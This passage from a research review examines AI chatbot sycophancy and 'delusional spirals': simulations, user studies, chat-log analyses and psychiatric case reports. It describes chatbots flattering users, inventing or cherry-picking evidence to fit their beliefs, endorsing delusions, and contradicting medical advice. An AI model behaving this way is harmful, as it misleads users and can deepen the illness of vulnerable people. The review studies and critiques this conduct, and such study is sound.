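3. The chatbot either reports one piece at random or, when it is being sycophantic, reports whatever best supports the opinion, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if the chatbot were impartial.

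Each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one answer or the other. She reaches 99% confidence in the wrong answer, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral, once she has seen 12 more reports for it than against it. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens half the time with one that is always sycophantic, because her first opinion is as likely to be wrong as right and the chatbot keeps supporting it. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in 10% of rounds causes significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

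A chatbot that invents evidence without regard to the user's opinion also causes some spirals, but at every error rate it causes fewer than a chatbot that agrees with the user, because its errors don't follow her beliefs.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduces the number of spirals but doesn't eliminate them. The chatbot can still choose a true report that supports what the user already believes, such as a child's severe reaction to a flu shot, and leave out a study that found no link between vaccines and autism.

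Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. She spirals much less often. She is most at risk from moderately sycophantic chatbots, because she soon notices constant flattery and starts to ignore it. True statements selected to support her belief mislead this wary user more often than invented ones do, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

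The simulation proves that a person can reason correctly and still end up almost certain of something false, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, and starts out undecided. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals become rarer when the user starts out leaning towards the truth, as most people would on whether they are living in a simulated world. The model doesn't include emotion, so a spiral doesn't require a warm or stirring chatbot.

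### Whether real people discount flattery

Some real people become suspicious. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which one user compared a sycophantic chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, while another said it was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users were similarly divided. Some decided its praise was meaningless and lost confidence in their own work, while others valued the validation and felt it had helped them.

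Suspecting a chatbot of flattery doesn't always stop a user's delusional spiral. Eugene Torres, the accountant who believed he was living in a simulation, and Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had found a world-changing formula, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them. According to Chandra and colleagues, both kept spiralling.

A general warning may help more with a chatbot that argues against someone than with one that agrees. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut persuasion by about half, but the AI in their experiments mostly opposed people's views, and opposition gives people a reason to look for faults. Cheng and colleagues' AI label is a weaker test of warnings because it showed who wrote the reply but not that the writer tended to flatter.

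Agreement can also be hard to notice because a chatbot may express it only through the examples it chooses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT model had the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People learned more from random examples, some of which fitted the true rule but contradicted what they expected. The ordinary model was more sycophantic here than in Rathje and colleagues' political conversations, so a chatbot that is balanced on one task may not be on another.

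### Conversations with people who had delusions

Transcripts show what chatbots wrote to people who developed delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, by their own or their families' account. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' about 78% of the time.

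More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, though this figure includes even messages that only summarised what the user had written. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, for example by telling someone that an insight was worth billions. The logs weren't compared with those of people who came to no harm, so it's unclear whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic.

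*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs of this kind to study who was influencing whom. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the conversations better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but a user who is becoming ill might write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replies.

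Case reports give more medical detail, which often suggests causes besides the chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and total insomnia, so a physical illness may have contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose illness began with drug use. A chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

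### How common these delusions are

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, about themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four people died by suicide.

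None of this evidence shows how common this harm is. People contacted the group because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, and nobody verified their accounts. The same is true of the nearly 300 cases the group had counted earlier. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. The review doesn't rely on people coming forward, but it would miss anyone whose psychiatrist didn't ask about chatbots.

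The number of cases in a review can also be misleading. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as Case 21 and a review of other research as Case 22, although neither describes a particular patient.

Most of the dated harms in Morrin and colleagues' collection began between April and September 2025. This timing fits two changes to ChatGPT in April, the flattering GPT-4o update and a feature that let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. But ChatGPT's use was also growing quickly, and fewer than half of the accounts gave a date.

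### Whether these users were already vulnerable

Many of the people in published cases had a history of mental illness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists people with bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and earlier drug-induced psychosis. In Morrin and colleagues' collection, 32.4% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. That is probably too low, because the form for friends and relatives didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people who reported their own cases, the figure was 54.7%, although only 8.4% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

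Sometimes the delusion clearly came before heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. His heavy chatbot use began later, while he was responding poorly to medication.

On the other hand, Torres had no history of mental illness, and 44.9% of Morrin and colleagues' accounts suggested a new illness. But everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, so the lack of an earlier diagnosis doesn't rule out vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues argue that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, but their evidence is about people feeling they were right in a quarrel, which is very different from having a delusion.

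Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and a chatbot's sycophancy act together. This is the most plausible reading of the cases, though still a hypothesis. If someone with bipolar disorder would have stayed well without months of validation from a chatbot, the validation is part of the cause, even though the person was already vulnerable.

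### Recovery and outside contact

Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence. A chatbot user who still holds a delusion after seeing a doctor is behaving as other patients with delusions do, so this isn't evidence that the chatbot made the belief unusually stable.

There is little evidence on recovery. Morrin and colleagues' accounts mention recovery in 8 cases and continuing symptoms in 30, but most mention neither, so we can't conclude that only 4% recovered. The researchers also didn't code what had helped, so we can't tell whether contact with a sceptical friend or doctor contributed to the 8 recoveries. The worked example suggests that one reason a single contact might fail is that the patient can return to a chatbot that still agrees with them. Shah and Morrin describe a patient whose chatbot contradicted his doctors.

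Users may also remain fond of a chatbot after they stop trusting what it said. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study told a chatbot that it was only an AI and might have lied, but that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".
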